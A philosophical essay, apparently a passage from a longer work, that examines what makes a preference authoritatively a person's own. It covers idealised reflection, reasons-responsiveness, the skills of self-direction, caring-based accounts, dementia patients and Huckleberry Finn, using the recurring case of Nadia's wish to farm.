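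So the idea of a guaranteed result helps with cases of torture and indoctrination, but judgement is still needed. Christman has to rely on some standard of good reflection, such as openness to considerations on either side. This standard is a value, though a less controversial one than a standard for how people should live, and an account can include it without limiting what people can prefer.

### Order, mood and stopping point

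Even if people agree on what counts as distortion, two undistorted reflections might reach different conclusions. Philosophers of well-being have faced this difficulty with theories on which a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed about the lives open to her.

Norlin (1995) reviews two objections to these theories by Connie Rosati. The first is that a fully informed adviser may care about things the person does not. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how someone hurts her friends by listing their faults, but a person without empathy may not be moved by the adviser's wishes. The second is that an adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" would need a character so changeable that she would have no standpoint from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that these objections affect only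 theories that require full information, not those that require as much as the person is capable of knowing. Christman largely avoids them for the same reason, since he has the person examine her traits piecemeal, from within her own practical identity.

David Sobel's objection is harder to answer. *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs his 1994 paper as arguing that the adviser has to live through the possible lives to compare them. If she remembers the earlier lives, they change her experience of the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she judges them in separate states of mind, and her judgements may conflict. A commenter on a later post, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, questions whether living a life always makes someone a better judge of it, since a heroin addict thinks heroin is a great idea. This is a fair point against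 Sobel's demand for experience, but learning facts can change a person too, and then the order in which she learns them matters.

Nadia's case can illustrate this. Suppose she reads an honest record of her year of talks and also spends a month working on a neighbour's farm. The record shows that the adviser brought up farming first and often returned to it, while the farm work brings back happy childhood summers. If she reads the record first, she becomes suspicious, and her pleasure on the farm feels like something the adviser taught her to feel. If she works on the farm first, she finds an old love of the place, and the record then seems to show that the adviser noticed it before she did.

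Suppose a score above zero means that she accepts the wish, and a score below zero means that she is alienated from it. The record lowers her score by 2 if the score is zero or below when she reads it, and raises it by 1 if the score is above zero. The farm work raises her score by 2 if the score is zero or above, and lowers it by 1 if the score is below zero. These numbers are made up and represent only that she interprets each thing in light of her attitude at the time.

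| Starting score | Considered first | After the first | After both | After going over both again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Record of the talks | −2 | −3 | −6 |
| 0 | Farm work | +2 | +3 | +6 |
| −1 (a bad week) | Farm work | −2 | −4 | −7 |

In the first two rows, Nadia considers the same material and nobody lies to her or drugs her, yet she reaches opposite verdicts. Going over the material again only strengthens whichever verdict she reached. In the third row, a low mood at the start is enough to reverse the result of doing the farm work first. Someone could say that suspicion distorted her reading in the first row, or that nostalgia did in the second, but to decide between them we would already need to know whether the wish was hers.

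Carlsmith raises the same doubts about idealised reflection in general. The result may depend on the order in which a person reads certain books, on the weather or on what she had for breakfast, and it is not obvious why she should decide when she is calm rather than when her emotions are strong. Reflection also has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of a person thought about something for a thousand years, one could still ask what a hundred copies would conclude in a billion. Asking the person which procedure she trusts once she has been through it doesn't help either, because each of the two Nadias could say that her own order of reflection had opened her eyes.

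Christman's conditions deal with part of this, because they require reflection to be sustained over a variety of circumstances, so one bad week should not decide the matter. But Nadia can first learn about the adviser's role only once, and varying her later circumstances won't undo the effect of what happened before she learned of it. Her practical identity may not settle the matter either, since the month on the farm may change that identity.

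The criterion could specify how many fair reflections must come out in favour of a commitment. If all of them must, very few commitments will qualify, because most people could come to reject almost anything if they reflected on it in an unlucky order. If one is enough, almost every commitment will qualify. Requiring a majority sounds sensible, but there is no obvious way to count the possible orders of reflection.

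A better reply may be to accept that the test sometimes gives no answer. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares the test to baldness, a concept we can use even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Carlsmith notes that his possible idealised selves may disagree about a lot, but none of the plausible ones would devote their lives to eating bricks. The revolutionary might disavow her devotion no matter what order she learned the facts in, and most people's love for their children would survive any order.

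Quante's own proposal is useful for cases like Nadia's. He would presume that people are autonomous and put the burden of proof on whoever raises a specific doubt. A split result does not meet that burden, so it would not give Nadia's colleagues grounds for disregarding her wish. This presumption protects her from interference, but it does not show that the wish is hers.

Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves can advise her but cannot choose for her, and that she partly creates herself by choosing. Christman makes a similar point when he writes that people partly construct themselves by committing themselves to views in public discussion, even if they are mistaken about their motives. If Nadia learns what the adviser did, understands that she might have reacted differently, and still commits herself to farming, this seems a better reason to call the wish hers than either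 imagined verdict. But this reason depends on what she actually does, so it doesn't apply to the contented brothers, who have never made such a choice.

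## Responding to reasons and having the skills of self-direction

Learning what the adviser did would help Nadia only if she could use the knowledge. If the record showed that a land agent had been paying the adviser, she would need to see why that mattered and be able to change her mind. Some philosophers think abilities like these matter more to self-government than a person's attitude to her own desires.

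People often treat three different ideas as one. Responding to reasons means noticing the facts that count for or against doing something, and acting on them. Following one's own reasoning means doing what one has concluded one should do, even if the reasoning began with a mistake. Having the skills of self-direction means being good at things like introspection and imagination, which people use to work out what they want.

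Suppose the seller of a farm shows Nadia forged accounts. She calculates correctly from the figures that the farm would support her, and she buys it. She has followed her own reasoning and used her skills well, but she has not responded to the farm's real losses, which were a strong reason not to buy. The reverse can happen too, as when an experienced nurse rightly calls for help because something about a patient worries her, before she can give any argument for doing so.

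Susan Wolf's 1987 essay *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* describes a more extreme case. JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who gives him a special education and lets him watch the daily business of ruling. JoJo adores his father and grows up to act like him, sending people to prison or the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him, and on reflection he wants to be this sort of person, so he passes Frankfurt's test. Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. She would also require sanity, which includes the ability to tell right from wrong.

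The case is better evidence about blame than about authority. Nobody should help JoJo torture people, even if the wish is truly his, so it is hard to tell whether the wish has no authority or has some that is outweighed. If he asked for jazz at his birthday party, his moral blindness would seem irrelevant to whether that request had authority.

### Grades of responsiveness

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the best-known account of responding to reasons in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their account concerns moral responsibility, so it needs some adapting to serve as a criterion of authority. They assess the "mechanism" behind an action, meaning how the action came about, such as through ordinary deliberation or a hypnotist's command. They ask what the person would do if the same mechanism operated in other situations where there was sufficient reason to act differently. Being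 receptive to reasons means recognising them, and being reactive means choosing and acting on those one recognises.

A mechanism is strongly responsive if the person would always recognise a sufficient reason and act on it. Responsibility does not require this much. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a shoplifter who knows he shouldn't steal and could resist, but steals anyway. He is not strongly responsive, yet he is surely to blame.

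A mechanism is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which the person would recognise a sufficient reason and act on it. This condition is too weak, because another shoplifter might meet it even though he could stop himself only if a teenager in the café next door were reading a particular novel. Responding to several such bizarre reasons would not be enough either. McKenna describes Edwina, who helps a man called Edward and would have refrained only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song or had smelled of garlic.

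Fischer and Ravizza therefore settle on moderate responsiveness, which sets different standards for the two abilities. The person must be regularly receptive, which means that the reasons she would recognise, some of them moral, form a pattern that an outsider who knew her values and beliefs could understand. They imagine an interviewer looking for this pattern by asking her about a range of cases. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) gives the example of someone who sees that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket but not that $6 million is, and who is therefore not regularly receptive. Reactivity requires only one situation in which the person would act on a sufficient reason.

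In each of ten hypothetical situations, Nadia has sufficient reason to stay in medicine. In some, the farm loses money or floods every spring. In one, her father is seriously ill and needs her nearby, and in another, she has promised to see a group of patients through their treatment. She would recognise the reason in eight of the ten. The two she would miss both depend on water-rights law, which she has never understood. She would act on only one of the eight, her father's illness. In the other seven, she would admit that she ought to stay but leave anyway.

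| Grade | What it requires | Does Nadia meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | She recognises the sufficient reason and acts on it every time | No. She misses two and fails to act on seven more |
| Moderate | She recognises such reasons in an understandable pattern and acts on at least one | Yes |
| Weak | She recognises and acts on at least one | Yes |

Moderate responsiveness depends on the pattern of reasons Nadia recognises rather than on her score. She could score eight out of ten and still not be moderately responsive if she saw that losing £40,000 a year was a reason to stay but not that losing £60,000 was.

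Fischer and Ravizza defend the view that acting on one reason in eight is enough by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any of them. Many critics reject this claim. According to *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014), Mele constructed a case to show that weak reactivity is inadequate, and McKenna has suggested requiring somewhat more reactivity.

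Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, leave open how much reactivity the threshold for responsibility should require, but argue that people above it can be responsible to different degrees. Marcia, who is depressed, fails to collect a friend from the airport, although she knows she promised. She would have left her flat for a million dollars, or if it had been on fire. Thomas breaks the same promise because a favourite film is on television, but he would have gone if the film had been slightly duller. Both are weakly reactive, but Marcia's situation would have had to be much more different for her to act, so Coates and Swenson think she is less responsible. On this view, because a parent's illness, an ordinary event, would keep Nadia in medicine, she is more reactive than she would be if only something as extreme as a fire could keep her there.

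Fischer and Ravizza's low threshold is easier to justify for blame than for authority. We want to be able to blame the weak-willed shoplifter, and the fact that he could have stopped is enough for that, but it doesn't show that his urge to steal represents him. If Nadia would still leave medicine in seven situations where she thought leaving was a mistake, her colleagues could reasonably wonder whether the wish to leave represented her. A criterion of authority should probably require more reactivity than Fischer and Ravizza do.

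They also require that the mechanism be the person's own. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains that secretly stimulating someone's brain with electronics could make her respond to reasons in the right way, but the practical reasoning would not be hers. Their test for ownership is subjective. Roughly, a person must see herself as the source of what she does when she acts from the mechanism, accept that others may fairly judge her for it, and base this view of herself on her evidence. Owning a way of deciding is different from owning a desire, so Nadia could own her ordinary deliberation even if the adviser had given her most of what she deliberates about.

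### Following one's own reasoning

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith coined the word "orthonomy", or right rule, for an ideal they prefer to autonomy. O'Shea, in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, distinguishes two versions. In the narrow version, a person's desires follow her deliberation and are as strong as the values behind them. Someone who judges a risky project worthwhile but is too frightened to attempt it falls short. JoJo could fully meet this narrow standard. The broad version also requires a person's deliberation itself to respond to reasons.

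Alfred Mele's conditions in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) are mostly about a person's own reasoning. He starts with someone who has ideal self-control, meaning she reliably does what she judges best, then adds three conditions. Her attitudes must not result from compulsion or coercion, unless she arranged the compulsion herself. Her beliefs must let her deliberate in an informed way about what concerns her. She must also be a reliable deliberator, but none of the conditions requires her values to be good.

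The condition about beliefs still makes a person's self-direction depend partly on facts outside her mind. Mele's Connie chooses carefully among investment plans, but the company selling them has systematically deceived her. His King George rules against his own deepest commitments because his staff distort the reports he receives. Both have excellent self-control but seem to lack control over what they are doing.

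Michael McKenna denies that ignorance of this kind undermines autonomy. In his example, Tal gives a sick friend poison from a mislabelled bottle. McKenna thinks Tal acts autonomously because he is following his own principle of trying to help. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, replies that this argument works only because the principle is modest. Tal wants to help his friend, not merely to try, and Connie wants a secure retirement, not a plan that looks secure on her evidence. This seems right, and it explains why false information can weaken a preference's authority. If Connie asks her bank to transfer her savings, her request rests on a false belief, and carrying it out would defeat her purpose.

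### The skills of self-direction

Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a competence, like speaking a language. In *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989) and later work, she describes skills that people use together to discover what they want, decide what sort of person to be and act accordingly. These include introspection, memory, imagination, communication and reasoning, as well as the resolve to carry out a decision and resist pressure to abandon it. For Meyers, a person's authentic self emerges and keeps changing as she exercises these skills, rather than existing fully formed for introspection to discover.

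On this approach, autonomy comes in degrees. Someone may have the skills to decide how to spend a weekend but never have used them on larger questions, such as whether to marry or what work to do. Meyers thinks a woman brought up for a traditional role often has some autonomy in smaller matters, and so can speak for herself about them, even if her upbringing gave her little practice in planning a life.

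Philosophers disagree about how far these skills connect a person to real reasons. O'Shea counts Meyers among those who think autonomy requires a demanding kind of rationality, while Knutzen classifies her account as formal, meaning that it sets no standard of value. The disagreement is understandable, because a good imagination will often help someone notice reasons she would otherwise have missed, but JoJo could also use one to think of new ways to be cruel.

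In *Liberation from Self* (1995), Bernard Berofsky argues that autonomy depends mainly on how a person engages with the world, and that the search for a true self behind her choices is misguided. An autonomous person is objective, in that she engages with things as they are, undistorted by old fears or rigid habits. On his view, a trait may be deeply part of someone and still interfere with her autonomy. Nadia's happy memories of childhood summers may be deeply part of her, but if they stop her from noticing that the soil is poor, they make her less autonomous as a buyer of land.

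Imagination matters because people can recognise a reason when someone points it out without ever thinking of it themselves. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* reviews experiments on autism that suggest the two abilities are distinct. Autistic participants reasoned as well as others about an imagined situation when the experimenter stated it. In one study, 44 per cent of those who did so also passed a test that, on the researchers' interpretation, required them to think of the alternative themselves, compared with 76 per cent of the comparison group. A few small tasks cannot settle much about how anyone makes decisions, but they do suggest a weakness in Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interview. Because the interviewer supplies the possibilities, Nadia might answer every question sensibly even if she would have thought of only two or three of those possibilities herself.

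### Knutzen's case against formal views

Knutzen calls a view of autonomy formal if it allows a choice to be autonomous whatever its value, and does not require the person to have any ability defined in terms of real values or reasons. Frankfurt, Christman and Gerald Dworkin all hold formal views. Knutzen thinks autonomy requires a normative capacity, the ability to recognise and respond to the values and reasons that bear on a choice. Knutzen's dissertation, *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020), therefore treats authenticity as secondary.

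Knutzen's first argument is that autonomous people are responsible for their choices, which is part of why others should let them live with the results. Formal views can explain how a choice reveals what someone is like, but Knutzen thinks responsibility requires more. A person who cannot see what makes one option better than another is like someone throwing darts in a blindfold. If a precocious seven-year-old wants to do something dangerous, the fact that she has a settled outlook of her own might count in favour of letting her, but her appreciating the risk would count for much more. This example is persuasive about interference but less so about ordinary requests, since a child who wants the red cup rather than the blue one gives us some reason to hand it over even if she doesn't appreciate any reason for preferring it.

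Knutzen's second argument is that if ignorance of facts can reduce autonomy, ignorance of values should be able to as well. Most people accept that a smoker who has never heard of the health risks is less autonomous in smoking than one who has. Knutzen asks why the same shouldn't be true of a smoker who knows the risks but doesn't realize that they are bad for her or give her any reason to stop.

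A formal theorist seems to have an answer in Knutzen's own treatment of Connie. Her false beliefs matter because they keep her from the secure retirement she wants, whereas a mistaken value need not keep a person from anything she wants. Someone who sees nothing bad in a short life, for example, may get exactly what she wants by smoking. This gives the theorist a principled reason to treat ignorance of facts differently from ignorance of value, at least when the person's values are consistent. Knutzen's argument is stronger when a mistaken value conflicts with other things the person cares about.

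Knutzen's third argument starts from the reasons people have to promote autonomy and to respect it. Parents want their children to have worthwhile options and to be able to appreciate them, and it would be odd to care about only one of these. It is less obvious why anyone should want to promote, for example, harmony between higher-order and lower-order desires for its own sake. Knutzen grants that formal views partly explain the reasons to respect autonomy. The strong reasons to honour an unconscious Jehovah's Witness's known objection to a transfusion seem to depend on how deeply the belief is hers. But Knutzen doubts that this is enough to explain why others should not interfere when someone makes a ruinous choice about her own life.

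One difficulty is that an ability to respond to reasons isn't worth much if it is never used. If autonomy is only the ability, it is unclear why we should promote it. But if autonomy requires using the ability successfully, bad choices cannot be autonomous and lose the protection that autonomy gives. Knutzen suggests that the ability is valuable as an opportunity, and that "autonomy" may cover two ideals, being answerable for one's choices and choosing well. Only the first is useful for deciding whether a preference has authority, because an unwise preference can still have it.

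### Good government and self-government

Christman objects that a person who responds correctly to objective reasons may be well governed without governing herself. He thinks requiring this response would reduce autonomy to "merely being a clear thinker" and would disqualify everyone some of the time.

O'Shea defends robust rational capacities against each part of this criticism. Responding to reasons takes more than clear thinking, because the reasons have to shape what a person feels and wants, and she often notices them through feelings such as concern or unease. On strictness, O'Shea replies that autonomy may be demanding because it is an ideal of character that people can approach by degrees. That reply works for an ideal but not for a condition of authority, because most adults' preferences need authority now and few people reach the ideal.

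The most serious worry about requiring responsiveness to reasons is that it leaves out the self. O'Shea points out that Christman also sets rational standards, since he excludes manifestly inconsistent beliefs and desires. If a person did not accept consistency as a standard, Christman would be imposing it on her from outside. Recognising a reason also differs from obeying somebody. The authority of reasons may come from outside a person, but the ability to recognise them is one of her own most important abilities, and she uses it whenever she plans or argues.

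O'Shea admits that reason can tyrannise over the rest of a person, an idea from Friedrich Schiller. Someone who always does the right thing by crushing her fears and affections only partly governs herself. To govern herself fully, she needs education and practice until her feelings work with her judgement.

This defence shows that responding to reasons is compatible with self-government, and the objection is much weaker if a person only needs the ability to respond to them. Bob, who refuses the feeding tube, can weigh the risks against the benefits even if he weighs them badly. But if there are equally good reasons to farm and to practise medicine, two doctors with equally good judgement may choose differently, and their judgement doesn't explain why farming is the life one of them can rightly call hers. Nadia's choice also wouldn't become more her own if an adviser with better judgement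 made it for her. Responsiveness to reasons therefore seems to be part of what gives a person control over her preferences, while something else, such as her commitments or what she cares about, determines which preferences are hers.

### Experts and thresholds

If autonomy depends on recognising real reasons, people who are better at recognising them might claim a right to overrule the rest. A financial expert could tell Nadia that she does not appreciate the case for a pension, and a moral expert could make similar claims about many more of her choices. Christman worries that people would then get more protection from paternalism the better they judge.

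Knutzen answers by separating how autonomous people are from whether they are autonomous enough. Everyone above some threshold, which can be low, has the same right to decide about their own life. The right depends on having the ability, so a person does not lose the right by using the ability badly. Others should also not look into exactly how competent someone above the threshold is. Knutzen calls this restraint "opacity respect," a term borrowed from Ian Carter. Institutions may have further reasons, such as the risk of error and abuse, to use simple tests that nearly everyone passes.

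These replies work against an expert who is merely better than Nadia, because being better gives nobody a right to decide for her. They work less well against an expert who claims that she falls below the threshold. Somebody has to set that threshold, and if the relevant ability is recognising real values, that person's views about value will influence who passes. The danger is smaller when the test involves plain facts and familiar reasons, such as pain, than when it involves contested questions, such as whether a religious life is worth living. A requirement that Nadia be able to reject false social norms would be especially easy to abuse.

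### Blind spots

Thresholds for the whole person also overlook that people are often sensible about most things but hopeless about one. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps a man in the face to amuse a friend. Tony can see anyone else's pain, including Jessica's, as a reason not to slap them, but he is unable to see this man's pain that way. His responsiveness is otherwise normal, so he seems to count as moderately responsive and therefore as responsible for the slap, even though he could not have recognised the reason against it. If Fischer and Ravizza say instead that Tony's pattern of recognition is too strange to count as moderately responsive, they also have to excuse him for slapping Jessica, although he knows why he shouldn't.

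Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add a requirement that the person be able to recognise the reason that actually counts against what she is doing. They also consider saying that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all. This has some appeal, since we would not believe a man who said he could see why he should keep his promise to Jim but not why he should keep his promise to Jill. But someone might be blind to a whole type of reason, and the problem would return.

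Suppose the farm Nadia wants is very remote. She would advise any friend against living there because of the loneliness, but she cannot see her own loneliness as a reason. She is like Tony, except that the suffering she overlooks is her own. She lacks control over this preference under the added requirement, even if she is sensible about everything else.

Her wish to live there could still have authority, for two reasons. First, she is competent in general, and everyone has blind spots, including whoever would decide in her place. If one blind spot were enough to justify taking over a decision, anyone's decisions could be taken over. Coates and Swenson mention Jared, who grew up without table manners and is not very sensitive to reasons of etiquette. It would be absurd to conclude that he has no say over how he eats at home. Second, as with the Jehovah's Witness, the wish may be deeply hers,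 which counts for something even where her judgement fails.

But the blind spot weakens the case for helping her. Someone who helps Nadia find the farm relies partly on her judgement that it would suit her, and that judgement leaves out something important. The helper has a reason to raise the matter first, and perhaps to suggest that she lease for a winter before buying.

It is also easy to mistake a disagreement for a blind spot. Nadia may have thought about loneliness and decided that she minds it less than other people do. Her advice to her friends is some evidence of a blind spot, though not conclusive, because they may be more sociable than she is. The evidence would be stronger if she agreed that a friend like her in every relevant way should stay in town, but could not see why the same was true of herself.

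## Caring without reflective endorsement

Nadia's wish to live on the remote farm could be deeply hers even though she overlooks her own loneliness. Several philosophers explain this by holding that a preference is a person's own if it expresses something she cares about, even if she has no second-order volition or other attitude toward her own desires.

Accounts of autonomy based on caring are appealing partly because philosophers have found it hard to say how much reflection autonomy requires. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that weak requirements of self-appraisal are refuted by counterexamples, while strong ones exclude people who seem autonomous. It holds that the motive of care, rather than any procedure of reflection, makes an action autonomous. This motive connects a person's passing desires to her values.

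### What caring involves

People want many things they don't care about. Frankfurt gives the example of an idle urge to flick away a crumb. Someone may be willing to act on the urge, but she wouldn't mind if it went away. When she cares about something, she also wants to keep wanting it, and she will try to revive the desire if it fades.

This is a desire about a desire, so Frankfurt's later work still relies on higher-order desires. He thinks people can care about things only because they can step back from their own minds and respond to what they find there. He still counts small children as wantons.

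Shoemaker (2003), in *Caring, Identification, and Agency*, gives emotions a more central place. A person who cares about something tends to feel joy when it does well and distress when it does badly. If a desire depends on such a care, she identifies with it without having to do anything further. Frankfurt treats love as one kind of caring and agrees that strong feelings usually accompany it, but he denies that they are essential and thinks love is a matter of the will. A mother who loves her child cannot help counting the child's needs as reasons, and there are things she could not bring herself to do. Frankfurt calls these constraints volitional necessities, and he thinks a person without any would choose arbitrarily. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes that such a person's choices would be arbitrary. Nadia might well have come to care about boats instead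 of farms, but that alone seems a poor reason to doubt that she cares about farms.

Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, proposes that a person's deepest self consists of her cares, and gives four marks of caring. Nadia cares about farming if she wants it for its own sake and not just to escape night shifts, if she is motivated to go on caring about it, if she tends to judge it worthwhile, and if her emotions depend on how it goes. To test for the second mark, Sripada imagines a pill that would erase the attitude, and someone who wouldn't mind losing it that way has only a desire.

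Sripada acknowledges that this second mark resembles Frankfurt's wanting to go on wanting, so the account may still involve some second-order attitudes. But a person can want to go on wanting something without stepping back to appraise anything. For example, a child may be upset to hear that she will one day lose interest in her toy rabbit.

All four marks are dispositions, so people can be wrong about what they care about. In Sripada's version of an example from Watson, a man with a puritanical upbringing believes that he cares about sexual propriety, but he may really care about pleasing his family and church. Nadia could make a similar mistake. If the adviser's praise thrills her but she feels nothing when hail flattens her neighbour's barley, she probably cares more about the adviser's approval than about farming. Anyone emotionally dependent on a partner or an AI system could also make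 this mistake.

### Jaworska's argument

Agnieszka Jaworska's *Caring and Internality* (2007) argues that neither caring nor "internality", a desire's belonging to the self, depends on reflection. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Young children and some people with Alzheimer's disease care about things. A small child comforts a crying parent, for example, and a partly senile woman enjoys helping to cook her family's dinner.
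2. These people have little or no ability to step back and assess their own motives, so caring cannot require that ability.
3. Caring is a structured set of emotions, desires and expectations centred on one thing. A child who cares about her mother worries when her mother is ill, feels relieved when she recovers, wants to be near her and expects her home in the evening.
4. Such structures connect the different times of a person's life. On theories of personal identity that descend from John Locke, connections of this kind make someone the same person over the years.
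5. An attitude that helps to hold a person together in this way belongs to her. Bratman had made this claim in his work on planning.
6. A care therefore belongs to the self, whether or not the person has ever reflected on it.

A follower of Frankfurt could deny the first step and say that the child acts on a burst of sympathy. A single hug fits that description. But if the child asks the next morning whether her mother is still sad and has saved her a biscuit, it seems more natural to say that she cares.

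The fifth step looks weaker. A lifelong terror of water also connects different times in a person's life, since it brings the same feelings every summer and rules out the same jobs and holidays, but that doesn't make the terror more truly hers. A defender could reply that connecting a life is part of what caring does but only a side effect of a phobia. Sripada offers a more direct argument that doesn't rely on a theory of identity. If something has all four marks, it matters to the person, and her deepest self consists of the attitudes that specify what matters to her. Someone who would gladly take a pill to be rid of her terror is not committed to it in the way caring requires.

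### Patients with Alzheimer's disease

The argument has practical consequences for people with dementia. *Advance Directives* describes a medical student, Andrew Firlik, meeting Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order and did not appear to remember people's names, yet she seemed happy. Suppose that years earlier she had signed a document refusing any treatment that would prolong her life with dementia, and she now has pneumonia.

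The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin of earlier sections) thought her doctors should follow the document. He distinguished interests in having enjoyable experiences from "critical interests" in seeing what one values realized. A sailor's critical interest in preserving his wooden boat can continue after his death, so people can still look after the boat for his sake. Similarly, Ronald Dworkin held that a patient's interest in avoiding a life she considered undignified remains her interest when she can no longer understand it.

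Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) disputes Ronald Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests. Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, explains that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to have values with the ability to act on them in complicated circumstances. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second ability and leave the first. A patient in the middle stages may still be attached to her family and believe that helping others is good, but her short-term memory is too poor for her to work out how to act on either value.

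Suppose this patient once valued independence above everything and did not want to live with Alzheimer's disease, but now cares about closeness to her family and no longer about independence. Ronald Dworkin would give priority to her earlier wish. Jaworska thinks the patient can still supply the starting points of a decision, and that whoever decides for her should begin from those and work out the rest. This seems right about ownership, because needing help to work out how to achieve an end does not ordinarily make it less one's own, as when someone who cannot understand a contract hires a lawyer.

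Seana Shiffrin requires less than Jaworska does, since she thinks a patient's ability to control her experience by making choices deserves protection even if the choices express no values. The difference could matter for Margo. If she frets when her paints run out and music does not console her, she may care about painting. If any other pastime would do as well, she merely enjoys it, which on Jaworska's 1999 view would not give her present wishes authority over her earlier ones. But in the encyclopedia entry, Jaworska holds that even a patient who no longer counts as a person may have an interest in surviving strong enough to outweigh the earlier wish, whether or not her present wishes have authority.

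### How much authority caring gives

A person may ask for something that would damage what she cares about. In an example of Jaworska's, someone with dementia badly wants a new truck but does not realise that buying it would jeopardise his grandchildren's financial security, which he values. Anyone acting on his values would try to talk him out of buying the truck, and might have to refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly holds that the values of people who have never been competent to decide should guide whoever decides for them, but that one value should not be decisive if pursuing it would destroy the others.

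This puts the patient between Groll's Bob, whose refusal of a feeding tube works like an order, and Carl, whose refusal is one factor in a judgement about his good. What the patient cares about determines what others should aim at, and they may not substitute the aims of a generic reasonable person. But her caring doesn't entitle her to have every request granted. Caring seems to give authority to a person's ends, while full authority over a decision also requires some competence in judging how the decision affects those ends.

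### Huckleberry Finn

Competent adults can also act on a care that they judge to be wrong. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck feels terrible guilt about wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and concludes that he should turn Jim in. But when slave hunters question him, he finds that he can't, and he lies to send them away. Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* made the episode familiar to philosophers.

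In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) call this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, and it is inverse when the action is right and the judgement wrong. They think Huck deserves praise, which is hard to explain if his real self consists of his reflective judgements or higher-order volitions. On their whole-self view, how much praise or blame a person deserves for an action depends on how well the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated into her personality. They are better integrated the deeper they are and the less they conflict with her other deep attitudes.

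Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lessons philosophers have drawn from it. He relies especially on the final part, where Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's needlessly elaborate scheme for freeing Jim. This may show that Twain's Huck cares about Jim less steadily than philosophers suppose, but they could make the same points with an invented boy whose concern is steadier.

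A more serious difficulty is that readers approve of Huck's concern for Jim, which may be why they see it as his own. An Oxford University Press (2015) blog post discusses a study by Newman, Knobe and Bloom about a man who is attracted to men but believes that acting on the attraction is wrong. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to think that his feelings revealed who he was deep down. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a wider tendency to treat whatever is good in a thing as its essence, and warns against testing theories of endorsement on cases where this tendency affects people's judgments.

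A fairer test would reverse the values in Huck's case. Suppose a boy has concluded that slavery is wrong, but the man hunting for Jim is an uncle he adores. He can't bear to disappoint his uncle, so he tells him Jim is on the raft. If Huck's lie was his own, then the boy's betrayal was his own too. Sripada could accept that, because on his account people can care about bad things as genuinely as good ones. But anyone who feels that Huck was true to himself and the boy was not is probably judging how good their motives were, so Huck's case supports the caring view less than it seems to.

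*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* criticises accounts like Sripada's by considering people who follow a misguided judgement. Suppose Huck had obeyed his conscience and handed Jim over. If his self consisted only of his concern for Jim, the betrayal would not be his, which seems to excuse him too easily. Sripada can reply that selves are often divided. Huck presumably also cares about being respectable, and the betrayal would express that concern.

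### Compulsions and unwelcome cares

Some compulsions fail the test. Sripada's example is a woman who thinks her fear of house spiders is irrational. Nothing she cares about supports the fear, since the mere sight of a spider sets it off. Addiction is a harder case, because the unwilling addict presumably cares about pleasure, which the drug gives him. Sripada answers that the addict ranks pleasure far below his health and his relationships, so taking the drug does not express his self.

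Elsewhere, though, Sripada says that one care is enough to make an action self-expressive, even if the person's other cares oppose it. A woman devoted to her husband flirts with a colleague out of vanity, and Sripada counts the flirting as fully hers. It is not clear why a low-ranking care should make the flirting her own but not make drug-taking the addict's own. McConnell objects in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* that, in real cases, the account implies that people are responsible for relapsing while they are struggling to recover.

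The problem is easier to solve for authority than for responsibility. The woman's husband may fairly blame her for flirting, but a friend who knows how much she values her marriage has little reason to arrange a dinner for her and the colleague. A single care may be enough for blame, but for authority it seems better to adapt Arpaly and Schroeder's idea of integration, so that a preference has more authority when the care behind it is deeper and conflicts less with the person's other deep cares.

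An obsession can have all four marks of caring. A man whose lover has left him may want her back for her own sake, dread getting over her, think her wonderful and crave news of her. Frankfurt separates love from obsession and addiction by saying that people submit to obsession and addiction unwillingly, whereas a lover is wholeheartedly behind his love. He simplifies by stipulating that lovers never waver. But being wholeheartedly behind a desire is a kind of endorsement, so someone who has given up endorsement cannot use this distinction, and the obsessed man may not be unwilling anyway. The caring theorist has to accept that the obsession is his own and ask how it affects his work, his friendships and whatever else he cares about. If he cares about nothing else, the theorist has no grounds for denying it authority. This is a real problem for the view, although Frankfurt has much the same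 problem with the willing addict.

People can also care about something and rightly refuse to act on that care. Suppose a woman has left a violent husband whom she still loves. She is frightened when she hears he is in hospital, and the thought of no longer loving him grieves her. She asks her sister never to give her his number, even if she begs for it. She is right to disown her love if that means refusing to act on it, but mistaken if it means denying that the love is hers. Her reasons can come from other things she cares about, such as her safety and her children. Frankfurt thinks that when such a conflict cannot be resolved, a person can only cut herself off from one part of herself or endure the turmoil.

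### When care and endorsement conflict

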